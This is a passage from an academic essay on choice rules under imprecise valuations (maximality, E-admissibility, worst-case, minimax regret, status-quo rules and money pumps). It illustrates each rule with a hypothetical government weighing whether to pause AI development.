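The definition of E-admissibility needs a small correction. Suppose a riskier copy of Proceed has an expected loss of 1.0 + 0.11w. It ties with Proceed for the smallest loss at w = 0, so it counts as best on one valuation, although Proceed is better at every higher w. Bradley therefore requires an E-admissible option to be maximal as well.

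Even without the repair, if an option is best on some valuation, no rival can score higher on all of them. Such an option can fail to be maximal only if it ties with a rival wherever it is best, as the riskier copy of Proceed does. With the repair, every E-admissible option is maximal.

Every maximal option also survives interval dominance. If interval dominance excludes x, the lowest score of some option y is above the highest score of x. Then y scores higher than x on every valuation, so maximality excludes x too.

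The three rules can leave different sets of options. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares them using six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance excludes one bet, maximality excludes that bet and another, and E-admissibility excludes a third as well. If the chance of heads were known exactly, all three rules would select the bet with the highest expected payoff. More generally, narrowing the set of probabilities never brings back an option that a rule has excluded.

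### The five AI policies

The table shows the result for the five policies when w can take any value from 0 to 50. Losses are in billions of deaths or their equivalent, and a smaller loss means a higher score.

| Policy | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1.0 | 6.0 | permits | permits | permits |
| Delay | 1.5 | 4.0 | permits | permits | permits |
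| Short delay | 1.3 | 5.3 | permits | permits | excludes |
| Proceed without safeguards | 1.2 | 8.7 | permits | excludes | excludes |
| Arms race | 5.0 | 15.0 | excludes | excludes | excludes |

Interval dominance excludes only the Arms race, because its smallest loss, 5.0, is greater than Delay's largest loss, 4.0. Maximality also excludes Proceed without safeguards, because it is worse than Proceed at every weight.

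Short delay is harder to exclude. It has a smaller expected loss than Delay at weights below about 6.7 and than Proceed at weights above 15, so neither policy is better at every weight, and maximality permits Short delay. E-admissibility excludes it because at every weight some other policy has a smaller expected loss: Proceed below 10, Delay above 10, and both at exactly 10.

### Why interval dominance excludes so little

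Proceed without safeguards survives interval dominance because its range of losses overlaps with the range for every other policy. For example, its smallest loss is 1.2, which is below Proceed's largest loss of 6.0. But the first figure is calculated with w at 0 and the second with w at 50, and no acceptable valuation produces both. The government may be unsure how much the long-term future is worth, but that value is the same under both policies. Interval dominance ignores this because it compares only the range of losses for each policy.

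Interval dominance can give absurd results. If Delay were unavailable, it would permit the Arms race, because the smallest loss from an Arms race, 5.0, is below the largest loss from Short delay, 5.3. Yet at every weight the Arms race is worse than Short delay by the equivalent of at least 3.7 billion deaths. The rule is also sensitive to the upper limit on w. Delay's largest loss grows as that limit rises, and reaches 5.0 when the limit is 70. At limits of 70 or more, interval dominance excludes none of the five policies.

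Even if officials narrowed the range and agreed that w was between 20 and 50, interval dominance would still permit Proceed, although Delay would be better at every acceptable weight. Proceed's losses would run from 3.0 to 6.0 and Delay's from 2.5 to 4.0, so the two intervals would overlap.

Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter. Troffaes points out that for n options it requires only 2n calculations, two for each option's highest and lowest expected value, while maximality requires one for every ordered pair, or n² − n. For a hundred policies, that is 200 calculations instead of 9,900. Since interval dominance never excludes a maximal option, an analyst can apply it first and then use a stricter rule on the policies that remain. This approach may not help when choices come in sequence. Troffaes reports that analysts using interval dominance cannot rely on dynamic programming,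 the standard technique for breaking a long series of decisions into smaller ones.

Interval dominance is also appropriate when only the ranges are known. Suppose a different agency assesses each policy and reports only its best and worst figures, without the assumptions behind them. Nobody could then check whether two figures rely on the same weight, so any stricter rule would risk excluding a policy that is better on some acceptable valuation. In the AI example we know exactly how each loss depends on w, so there is no reason to stop at interval dominance.

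### Different valuations for different rivals

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains the difference between maximality and E-admissibility in terms of probabilities, but the same explanation works for weights. To show that an option is maximal, we may use a different weight against each rival. For example, Short delay has a lower expected loss than Proceed at w = 20 (2.9 versus 3.0) and a lower expected loss than Delay at w = 5 (1.7 versus 1.75). To show that an option is E-admissible, we need a single weight at which it does at least as well as every rival. Neither of these weights works for Short delay, because Delay does better at w = 20 and Proceed does better at w = 5.

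Levi objects to maximality mainly because it ignores how much better one option is than another. He imagines a choice between two gambles and doing nothing. The first gamble pays $55 if some hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. The second pays $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. The agent regards every probability for the hypothesis as permissible. Whatever the probability is, at least one of the gambles has an expected gain of $5 or more, so doing nothing is never best.

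Levi then changes the prizes to $45 and the losses to $55. At a probability of one half, each gamble now has an expected loss of $5, so doing nothing is best. E-admissibility excludes doing nothing in the first version and permits it in the second. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because each pair remains incomparable, but it is hard to believe that the change in stakes should make no difference.

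Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, applies the same idea to compromises. In his example, one ally in a war wants to stay the course, the other wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. Levi calls the compromise "second worst" if it is closer to the worst option than to the best for both allies. In that case, it is not the best option according to either ally's views or any average of them.

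Short delay is not the best of the three remaining policies at any weight from 0 to 50. Suppose the best policy at a given endpoint scores 1 and the worst scores 0. At w = 0, Proceed scores 1, Delay scores 0 and Short delay scores 0.4. At w = 50, Delay scores 1, Proceed scores 0 and Short delay scores 0.35. Every weight in between corresponds to a weighted average of these two scales, on which Short delay scores at most 0.4 and either Proceed or Delay scores at least 0.5.

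E-admissibility would permit a better short pause. If the pause's expected loss were 1.1 + 0.07w, it would score 0.8 at one end of the range and 0.7 at the other, and it would be the best option at weights from about 3.3 to 20. (A compromise that is close to the best option at one end and close to the worst at the other is best at some weight if and only if its two scores add up to at least 1.) E-admissibility therefore excludes only poor compromises, whereas maximality permits some poor ones as well as the good ones.

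E-admissibility depends on whether the weights in the middle of the range are acceptable. If w had to be either 0 or 50, the better pause would not be best at either weight, and E-admissibility would exclude it. Maximality would permit it whether or not the intermediate weights are acceptable, because adding them does not change the ordering. Levi thinks they should count as acceptable, because people who suspend judgment between two positions should not rule out the positions between them. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, who also defend E-admissibility, do not always require this. For w the requirement seems reasonable, since it would be strange to accept that losing the future could be as bad as no deaths or as bad as 50 billion deaths, but not as bad as 10 billion.

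### Why it matters what the valuations represent

Whether it matters that Short delay is never best depends on why there are several valuations. First, if one weight is correct but nobody knows which, some other policy is certainly better than Short delay. That alone doesn't rule out Short delay, because people sometimes have good reason to choose a safe option that they know is not the best. For example, someone who knows that one of two drugs will cure a patient and the other will kill them, but not which is which, should prefer a third drug that is certain to bring partial relief.

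But Short delay differs from the third drug. If the official assigns probabilities to the possible weights, each policy's expected loss depends only on the average weight. That average is between 0 and 50, and at every weight in that range either Proceed or Delay does better than Short delay. Levi makes the same point about his first pair of gambles, where even people who cannot say what their own probability is can work out that they should not do nothing.

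The result is similar if the valuations are sharpenings of a vague word, as on Broome's account. On every sharpening, some available policy is better than Short delay. So it is definitely true that some policy is better, even though no particular policy is definitely better. An official could accept this and still choose Short delay, but would have to admit that it is definitely not one of the best policies.

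Maximality is easiest to defend if the two losses are strictly incomparable. In that case no weight could be the correct one, and the weights only represent an ordering that has gaps. That Short delay is not best at any weight may then be an artifact of this representation. Levi disagrees, arguing that even when a person's judgments are indeterminate, and not merely hard to identify, an option is unacceptable if it is not best from any standpoint the person regards as permissible. His view is plausible if the official thinks someone could reasonably adopt each weight, but less so if the official regards every precise weight as a mistake.

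### A lottery between Proceed and Delay

There is also an argument against Short delay that does not assume E-admissibility. Suppose the government can toss a fair coin and adopt Proceed if it lands heads and Delay if it lands tails. The expected loss of this lottery is the average of the two policies' expected losses:

½(1.0 + 0.10w) + ½(1.5 + 0.05w) = 1.25 + 0.075w

The expected loss of Short delay is 1.3 + 0.08w, which exceeds the lottery's by 0.05 + 0.005w, so the lottery is better at every weight. The difference is 50 million deaths when w is 0 and the equivalent of 300 million deaths when w is 50. Short delay is therefore no longer maximal if the lottery is available.

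One of Troffaes's bets has the same weakness. It pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and it is maximal but not E-admissible. A lottery with a 20% chance of one of the other bets and an 80% chance of another has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes suggests that we should perhaps not regard the sure payment as optimal, even though none of the other bets is better.

No lottery over other available options can score higher than an E-admissible option on every valuation. An E-admissible option is best on at least one valuation, so no other option scores higher on that valuation, and neither does any weighted average of their scores.

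The converse also holds if every lottery over the available options is available and the set of probabilities is closed and convex. Maximality and E-admissibility then permit exactly the same options. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, builds on a theorem of Walley's about such sets. A convex set contains every average of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary. The range from 0 to 50 is closed and convex, and the theorem applies to it because expected loss changes with w at a constant rate, just as an expected value changes with a probability. The two rules also agree when there are only two options, with or without lotteries.

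Schervish and colleagues use the theorem's conditions to argue against relying on pairwise comparisons, as maximality does. Their version of maximality is slightly more permissive than the one defined above, because it excludes an option only if another option scores strictly higher at every probability in the set. Their example has three states of the world, three options, and a set of probabilities that is missing part of its boundary. One option would tie for best only on the missing part, so it is not best at any probability in the set, and E-admissibility excludes it. But no lottery between the other two options beats it at every probability in the set, because any such lottery either does worse close to the missing part or merely ties elsewhere on the boundary. Their version of maximality therefore permits the option even when all lotteries are available.

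The example shows that E-admissibility is not simply this permissive version of maximality with lotteries added. But it is less persuasive as a reason to prefer one rule for choosing between catastrophes. Maximality as defined above excludes the option too, because one of the other two options does at least as well at every probability in the set and better at some. The example also matters only if we can say whether the set includes its boundary, and an official who cannot say whether the highest acceptable weight is 50 or 51 cannot say whether the range includes its endpoint.

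The lottery argument against Short delay raises the more practical question of whether such lotteries are available. Levi thinks they usually are not, although he would welcome the argument's conclusion. He notes that if every lottery over the available options had to be available too, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A government could toss a coin, but other states might not accept the toss as the basis for a worldwide pause.

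Bradley doubts that lotteries would be relevant even if we could imagine them. If the choice is among Proceed, Delay and Short delay, it is unclear why losing to an option that is not on the list should count against Short delay. This is a good reply when the lottery is impossible, but it does not help a government that could use the lottery and prefers not to.

The lottery is better than Short delay before the coin is tossed, which is when the government has to choose. This advantage disappears once the coin lands, because the government then has either Proceed or Delay, and neither is better than Short delay. The same is true of many sensible gambles, so it is not by itself a reason to reject the lottery.

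### Bradley's case for maximality

Schervish and colleagues prove that neither maximality nor E-admissibility exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss although the person judges each one favorable. Avoiding Dutch books is a standard test of rationality, but it does not decide between these rules. Bradley compares the rules by asking how the choices they allow should change when options are added or removed.

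His main argument for maximality is a principle that he calls union consistency and Sen calls property gamma. If a rule permits an option on each of two menus, it should also permit that option on the combined menu. For example, someone who may choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and from a menu of steak and chicken, may also choose it from a menu of all three. Maximality satisfies the principle because if nothing on either menu is better than steak, nothing on the combined menu is better than it.

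E-admissibility violates the principle. It permits Short delay when the only alternative is Proceed, because Short delay is better at weights above 15. It also permits Short delay when the only alternative is Delay, because Short delay is better at weights below 6.7. But it excludes Short delay when all three policies are available. Bradley's example has the same structure, with two bets on a coin of unknown bias and the option of not betting.

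Defenders of E-admissibility can reply that the restaurant comparison is misleading. We assume that the diner has one set of tastes, which explains why steak is better than both fish and chicken. But the reason for choosing Short delay over Proceed is that the long-term future matters a great deal, while the reason for choosing it over Delay is that the future matters much less, and nobody can consistently give both reasons. If a choice should have a single coherent rationale, we should expect union consistency to fail here. Levi accepts the failure for a similar reason, since choosing an option that is best on one permissible valuation does not commit anyone to using that valuation in every other choice.

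Maximality looks more attractive if we treat the members of a set of weights as a committee that must make decisions together, as Bradley does with probabilities. Maximality excludes a policy only when there is an alternative that no member considers worse and at least one considers better. Every member prefers some other policy to Short delay, but those who give the future little weight prefer Proceed and those who give it a lot prefer Delay. If Short delay is already in place, its supporters can fairly ask what should replace it, and its critics have no answer that all of them accept.

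This reply is strongest when excluding a policy means agreeing on a replacement. E-admissibility requires no such agreement, because it permits both Proceed and Delay and leaves the committee to decide between them. The members can all agree to exclude Short delay if each would rather risk losing the vote than accept it. By the same lottery calculation as before, a member at a weight of 0 or 50 who expected each side to win half the time would prefer the vote to Short delay. But a member at w = 0 who was sure that the other side would win would prefer Short delay, with an expected loss of 1.3, to Delay, with an expected loss of 1.5.

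Bradley does not claim that every maximal option is reasonable, and concedes that some are very unattractive. He treats maximality as a minimum requirement, which may not be enough to justify a choice. He compares this with a vegetarian who rejects every meat dish on a menu but may still like some of the remaining dishes much more than others. On this view, the fact that Short delay is maximal rules out one objection to it, but the government still needs a reason to adopt it.

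## Rules that pick one of the remaining options

Maximality leaves the government with Proceed, Delay and Short delay, and E-admissibility leaves it with Proceed and Delay, but it can adopt only one policy. Sen would let it take any maximal option. Herlitz, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz, gives three reasons for wanting more than maximality. The first is that a series of choices, each permitted by maximality, can leave the government with an option worse than one it could have had. The second is that an official can give only a weaker justification for choosing between incomparable options than between equally good ones. If Proceed and Delay were equally good, an official who chose Delay could say that it was as good as anything else available. If they are incomparable, the official can say only that nothing else was better. The third reason comes from Chang, who thinks that even when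 we know either policy is permissible, there is still a real question about which one to adopt, and an arbitrary pick does not answer it.

A list of permitted policies is also a poor instruction for a large organization. One ministry could start enforcing a pause while another subsidized new data centers, and both would be following the list.

The government can choose a single policy from the list in four main ways. It can compare the policies' worst scores, compare how far each might fall short of the best available, keep the policy already in place, or add another criterion.

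### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest. In symbols, it chooses x to maximize min u(x), where the minimum is over all u in U. With w between 0 and 50, the largest expected loss is 6.0 under Proceed, 5.3 under Short delay and 4.0 under Delay, so the rule picks Delay. Troffaes compares this rule to a game against an opponent who sees our choice and then picks the probability that is worst for us, though here the opponent would pick the weight.

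The opponent would always pick 50, because every policy's expected loss rises with w. In this example, the worst-case rule is therefore the same as setting w to 50. If the official extended the range to the ten million that the total view could support, the total view alone would determine the choice, and the government would have to kill three billion people for a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of losing the future.

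Narrowing the range of w can reverse the choice. If the official became convinced that w was at most 9, Proceed's largest loss would be 1.9 and Delay's 1.95, so the rule would select Proceed instead of Delay. This cannot happen under maximality or E-admissibility, because an option they exclude stays excluded when the range narrows.

A less pessimistic rule compares options by a weighted average of their worst and best scores, with weight η on the worst. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, trace the idea to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Because expected loss changes with w at a constant rate, each policy's averaged loss equals its loss at w = 50η. An even split therefore gives the same answer as w = 25, and the rule picks Delay whenever η is above 0.2. In this example, using the rule amounts to choosing a single exchange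 rate, which the official could not justify.

When probabilities are imprecise, the worst-case rule can even pick an option that is not best at any probability in the set. For example, it picks Troffaes's sure payment of 2.35 because no other bet has a lowest expected payoff above 2.28.

The most interesting argument for the worst-case rule treats it as a way to complete an incomplete ordering. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) start from the fact that the preferences people can solidly justify are often incomplete, but people still have to decide. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. Two assumptions connect these standards. Consistency requires any objectively rational preference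 to be subjectively rational too. Under Caution, if an uncertain option is not objectively at least as good as a certain one, the person must regard the certain one as at least as good. Given these assumptions and some standard conditions, one option is objectively at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability distribution in a set, and the subjective preferences follow the worst-case rule, ranking options by their lowest expected utility over the same set.

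Consistency is hard to reject, but Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that Caution is much more demanding. In the AI example, the closest option to a certain one is a policy with no chance of losing the future, since its loss is the same at every weight. Suppose this policy would cause 3.9 billion expected deaths. Delay has a smaller loss at every weight below 48 but a slightly larger one at 50, so Caution favors the policy. Its expected deaths equal nearly half of everyone alive, which seems far too many to accept for an advantage that exists only at the top of the range.

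The theorem also assumes that the person can rank every option whose outcome does not depend on the uncertain facts. This is reasonable if the only difficulty is a lack of probabilities. But our official could not rank the war and the takeover even if each were certain to follow from its policy. The theorem therefore supports the worst-case rule for sets of probabilities more than for sets of weights.

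An older defense of the worst-case rule uses axioms that John Milnor published in 1954. A common objection to the rule is that it depends only on the state of the world with the lowest payoffs, however low these are. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms still characterize the rule when different states have different possible payoffs, provided that these overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, the axioms also allow a person to ignore the bad states. We can treat each weight as a state. Proceed, Delay and Short delay have losses between 1.0 and 1.5 at w = 0 and between 4.0 and 6.0 at w = 50, so for these policies the high weights are always the bad states. Including the Arms race restores the overlap, because it loses 5.0 even at w = 0. It would be strange if the case for focusing on w = 50 depended on whether such a bad policy was possible.

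### A common scale for the valuations

The worst-case rule, unlike maximality, compares scores across different valuations. Troffaes can take such comparisons for granted because he fixes the utility scale and varies only the probabilities. When the weights vary instead, the choice of scale can determine which option the rule picks.

So far the example has measured losses in present deaths, but we could instead measure them in lost futures by dividing each loss by w. Since we cannot divide by zero, let w range from 1 to 50. Proceed's loss becomes 1.0/w + 0.10 and Delay's becomes 1.5/w + 0.05. Both are largest at w = 1, where Proceed loses the equivalent of 1.10 futures and Delay 1.55, so the worst-case rule picks Proceed. With losses measured in deaths over the same range, it picks Delay. The incomplete ordering is the same on both scales, because dividing all of a valuation's scores by the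 same positive number does not change how that valuation ranks the policies.

One defence of using deaths as the unit is that people who disagree about w usually disagree about how much the future matters, and may well agree about how bad it is for someone alive today to die. But this is a further assumption, and it is hard to see what would make it true if the two losses are strictly incomparable. A common scale also removes one of the two reasons for using a range, so the worst-case rule suits only an official who cannot reasonably say how likely each valuation is to be correct.

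### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best available one. Regret here means a shortfall in value, not an emotion. The regret of option x on valuation u is the highest score of any option in A on u, minus u(x). The rule picks the option whose largest regret across U is smallest.

The table compares the largest losses and regrets for two ranges of w.

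| Policy | Largest loss, w from 0 to 50 | Largest regret, w from 0 to 50 | Largest loss, w from 0 to 14 | Largest regret, w from 0 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Delay | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Short delay | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.42 | 0.3 |

On the wider range, both rules pick Delay. If the government proceeds and w turns out to be 50, it falls short of the better option by the equivalent of two billion deaths. If it delays and w is 0, the shortfall is half a billion. On the narrower range, the worst-case rule still picks Delay, because Delay is better at w = 14. Minimax regret picks Proceed, because Proceed's shortfall at w = 14 is only 0.2 billion, while Delay's shortfall at w = 0 is 0.5 billion.

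This seems to be an advantage of minimax regret. It gives both ends of the range some influence and accounts for how much is at stake at each. It would also reject the policy with 3.9 billion expected deaths and no risk to the future, whose regret at w = 0 is 2.9. But it needs a common scale as much as the worst-case rule does. With w from 1 to 50 and losses measured in lost futures, Proceed's largest regret is 0.04 and Delay's is 0.45, so the rule picks Proceed instead of Delay.

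The rule can also pick a poor compromise. If w runs from 0 to 20, the largest regret is 0.5 for Proceed, 0.5 for Delay and 0.4 for Short delay, so it picks Short delay, even though that option is not best at any weight. The coin toss between Proceed and Delay would reduce the largest regret to 0.25, if the government could use it.

The usual objection is that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Over the range from 0 to 14, the rule picks Proceed. If a strict ban with an expected loss of 1.7 + 0.01w is added, the smallest loss available at w = 14 falls from 2.2 to 1.84, so Proceed's largest regret rises from 0.2 to 0.56. Delay's largest regret is still 0.5, at w = 0, and the ban's is 0.7, so the rule now picks Delay. Adding an option that the government doesn't adopt has changed its choice from Proceed to Delay. Delay is also no longer best at any weight, because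 Proceed is best below about 7.8 and the ban is best above that.

The worst-case rule avoids this problem because it ranks any two options the same way whatever other options are available, as *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) explains.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, makes menu dependence look less like a mistake by treating it as the behavior that reveals ambiguity, which is uncertainty that no single probability assignment can capture. Something similar is true of weights. Someone who minimized regret at a single weight would choose the policy with the smallest loss at that weight, and adding options they did not choose would never change their decision. On this view, the government's sensitivity to the ban is a sign that it has more than one weight. That explains why the effect occurs, but I doubt it would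 satisfy anyone who had to defend Delay to the supporters of Proceed.

Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that when decisions unfold over time, it is not obvious whether the menu should include options the person has already passed up. If the strict ban was feasible last year but no longer is, including it favors Delay and leaving it out favors Proceed.

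### The status-quo rule

Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986) leaves the ordering incomplete and adds an assumption he calls inertia. A person keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability in the set. The same rule works for weights. A government continues to proceed or delay, whichever it is already doing, whether w runs to 14 or to 50.

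The rule does not always keep the default in place. A government that starts with Proceed without safeguards may switch to Proceed, which is better at every weight, but not to Delay, which is worse at weights below 3. If it starts with an Arms race, any other policy would be an improvement, so whoever controls the order of proposals can control the result. If someone proposes Delay first, the government adopts it and later turns down Proceed. The reverse happens if someone proposes Proceed first.

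Bewley defends inertia as consistent with rationality and useful for explaining behavior, but he says that choosing a plan incomparable with the initial position would be equally rational. Inertia explains, for example, why people who disagree about a risk rarely bet against each other, and why people are reluctant to insure against risks that are hard to estimate, whereas someone following the worst-case rule would be keen to buy such insurance. This is reason to expect inertia in people, but it gives a government little reason to adopt inertia as a policy. Bewley adds that inertia makes life simpler because plans change less often, but that benefit is small when billions of lives are at stake.

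He also recognizes that the status quo is hard to define. Someone who planned for every contingency at the start of life would have no obvious status quo afterward. In his strictest version, when an option appears that the person had given zero probability, the status quo is whatever they were planning to do before it appeared. A looser version also covers options the person could have foreseen but did not plan for.

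The looser version can lead to a worse plan, as Bewley shows with a borrower who will earn either 3 or 5 and thinks the chance of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. If the borrower ignores the possibility that anyone will offer insurance, borrowing 2 may be reasonable. If insurance then becomes available, buying it is not an improvement at every probability in that range, so under inertia the borrower turns it down. But planning to borrow slightly more, and to buy a little insurance if it became available, would have been better at every probability in the range. A government that settled its AI policy without considering a treaty it could have foreseen might make the same mistake.

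The rule therefore needs a principled default. Current law, the government's announced plan and what would happen if the government did nothing may all differ, and on AI both sides can claim that their preferred option is the default. If officials may choose the default after seeing what the rule would recommend, the rule does not constrain them.

### Secondary criteria and contraction consistency

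The government could instead rank the remaining policies by something else, such as their cost or the outcome of a public deliberation. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, two-step models and justified choice*, calls this a two-step model. The first step removes every option that is not maximal, and the second picks the best of the rest by a secondary criterion. This answers the question that an arbitrary pick leaves open, but Herlitz shows that it can violate contraction consistency, the basic requirement that an option permissible on one menu should still be permissible on any smaller menu that contains it.

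Suppose the secondary criterion for choosing among the AI policies is cost to the public budget, and that Proceed costs $20 billion because safeguards are expensive, Delay costs $10 billion, and Proceed without safeguards costs nothing.

1. If all three policies are available, the first step removes Proceed without safeguards, because Proceed is better at every weight. Delay is cheaper than Proceed, so the government chooses Delay.
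2. If Proceed is unavailable, neither remaining policy is better than the other, so both survive the first step. Proceed without safeguards is cheaper, so the government chooses that.

Delay is the only permissible choice among the three policies, but it becomes impermissible when an option that the government was not going to choose is removed. Minimax regret violates the same requirement, since it permits Delay only when the strict ban is available. The worst-case rule satisfies the requirement because removing one policy does not change another's largest loss.

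A defender of two-step models could reply that Proceed matters even if nobody chooses it, because its availability gives the government a decisive reason to reject Proceed without safeguards. If Proceed becomes unavailable, that reason disappears. This explains the pattern, but an AI company that opposed a pause could still exploit it by persuading the government that safeguards were infeasible. Without Proceed as an option, the government would abandon Delay and allow development without safeguards.

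Applying the secondary criterion to each pair, without a first step, is no better, because it produces a cycle in which every policy loses to another. "Proceed" beats "Proceed without safeguards" at every weight, "Proceed without safeguards" beats "Delay" on cost, and "Delay" beats "Proceed" on cost.

To fix this, Herlitz restricts the secondary criterion. It must resemble an admissible way of making a vague word precise, settling the comparisons the first ranking left open without contradicting those the ranking made. He gives the example of comparing how enjoyable wines are. If it is unclear how lightness compares with richness, a drinker may decide that lighter wines are more enjoyable, but should not decide by asking which wine is better for the environment.

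In the AI example, the obvious way to satisfy contraction consistency is to choose one weight within the range and use it every time, because a single weight ranks the policies the same way on every menu. At w = 20, Delay is best whether or not Proceed is available. At w = 1, Proceed is the best of the three and Proceed without safeguards is better than Delay, so Delay is not chosen from either menu.

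The repair excludes cost as a tie-breaker. Public money does matter, but for that reason it belongs in the original valuation, alongside deaths and lost potential. A $10 billion difference there would be too small to make either Proceed or Delay better than the other. A two-step model lets that difference decide between them because the larger considerations do not.

This repair requires the government to choose a single exchange rate again. The government can say that several rates were acceptable, that it had to act, and that it committed to one to keep its decisions consistent. This seems more honest than claiming to have discovered the correct rate, although people who favor another acceptable rate can still ask why the government did not choose theirs.

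### Does choosing show that the options were comparable?

Each of these rules can lead a government to choose Delay over Proceed. Someone who defines preference as whatever a person chooses will conclude that the government prefers Delay and that the two policies were therefore comparable. Bewley describes how this definition eliminates incomparability. A person who has chosen one option either will or will not accept a small bribe to switch, and either response counts as a preference.

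He rejects the definition because it implies that people always do what they want, even under threat of violence. On his account, preferences explain only some choices. Gilboa and colleagues similarly separate the preferences a person can justify from those that guide the final decision. They also cite Michael Mandler's distinction between psychological preferences, which may be incomplete, and revealed preferences, which are complete but may be intransitive.

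The AI example gives another reason to separate choice from value. With w between 0 and 14, the worst-case rule picks Delay and minimax regret picks Proceed. If the policy a rule picks were always the better one, Delay would be both better and worse than Proceed. The status-quo rule shows this more clearly, because a government that follows it keeps whichever policy it starts with, though the value of each policy is the same either way.

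Incomparability can also show in behavior. A government following the status-quo rule would refuse to move from Proceed to Delay even if Delay were improved to cause ten million fewer expected deaths, and would also refuse to move from the original version of Delay to Proceed. If it thought the original policies equally good, the improvement would make it switch to Delay.

A critic might reply that if the government has good reason to follow the worst-case rule, it has more reason to choose Delay, so the two policies are comparable. Andersson and Herlitz answer this objection in their introduction, drawing on Chang's work. Things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect, just as Paris may be better than Slough for a romantic weekend without being better in every way. Delay and Proceed can therefore be comparable as choices for a government that has adopted a particular rule, but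 incomparable in how good their expected results are. The government can then defend its decision by defending the rule, but it cannot tell the people who lose out that the other policy would have been worse.

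## Money pumps and choices made in sequence

A government that may adopt any maximal policy can do serious harm by making two permitted choices in a row. Suppose it starts under Delay, with an expected loss of 1.5 + 0.05w, then lifts the pause and adopts Proceed, with an expected loss of 1.0 + 0.10w. Maximality permits this because Proceed has the smaller loss at weights below 10. Later the government reimposes the pause. By then companies have built more data centers and other states are less willing to cooperate, so enforcement causes more deaths and the expected loss is 1.6 + 0.05w. Maximality permits this too, because the new pause has a smaller loss than Proceed at weights above 12. The result is 100 million more expected deaths than if the government had kept the original pause, with the same chance of losing the future.

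The decision tree has two forks. At the first, the government either keeps Delay, which ends the sequence, or lifts the pause, which leads to the second fork. There it either continues with Proceed or reimposes the pause at the higher cost. The government learns nothing new between the forks. Each figure in the table covers the whole sequence, including any time when the pause is off.

| Course of action | Expected loss | w = 0 | w = 10 | w = 50 |
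|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Delay | 1.5 + 0.05w | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Lift the pause and continue | 1.0 + 0.10w | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Lift the pause and reimpose it | 1.6 + 0.05w | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

The last course is worse than the first at every weight. E-admissibility also allows it if the government applies the rule at each fork separately, because a weight below 10 justifies lifting the pause and a weight above 12 justifies bringing it back. With w between 0 and 50, the worst-case rule, minimax regret and the status-quo rule would all keep Delay at the first fork. The status-quo rule would also keep Proceed at the second.

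### Being allowed to lose and being forced to lose

A money pump is a series of choices, each allowed by an agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. In the best-known examples, the preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean offers three trades at $20 each, and the academic accepts them all and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

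An academic who knew which offers were coming would refuse the second trade. But Gustafsson shows that the dean can rearrange the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The academic then pays at the first step, because each refusal would lead to something they like less.

The government's ranking, by contrast, allows it either to reimpose the pause or to continue with Proceed. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the person to go along at every step. The pause case is non-forcing, so a rival state that hoped to profit from the government's reversals could not count on the second one, and might only have helped the government exchange Delay for a policy that is no worse.

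That is only a little comfort. If a rule for choosing between catastrophes allows a pointless loss of 100 million lives, it needs a supplement, whether or not anyone can profit from the loss.

Why two options are unranked may also matter. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the usual money-pump argument for transitive preferences fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but succeeds if they must be complete but may be indeterminate. Some sequences of choices may therefore be a problem for a person who regards hard comparisons as vague but not for someone who regards the options as strictly incomparable.

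### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

In his 2022 book, Gustafsson tries to show that incomplete preferences can force a loss as well as allow one. He calls a slightly worse version of an option a "souring" of it. Some of his premises are technical, but the main ones are these:

1. *Insensitivity to souring.* If two options are incomparable, we can make either of them slightly worse and they will still be incomparable.
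2. *Decision-tree separability.* Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point, and not on options they have already passed up.
3. *Unexploitability.* It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. *Rational decomposition.* If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
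5. *Future-choice independence.* Whether a choice is rational now may depend on what the person expects to do later, but not on what they actually go on to do.
6. *Backward induction.* A rational person works out what they would do at later forks and takes it into account at earlier ones, at least where they can reach those forks without making a mistake.
7. *Preferential invulnerability.* If some preferences would force a person to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation is.

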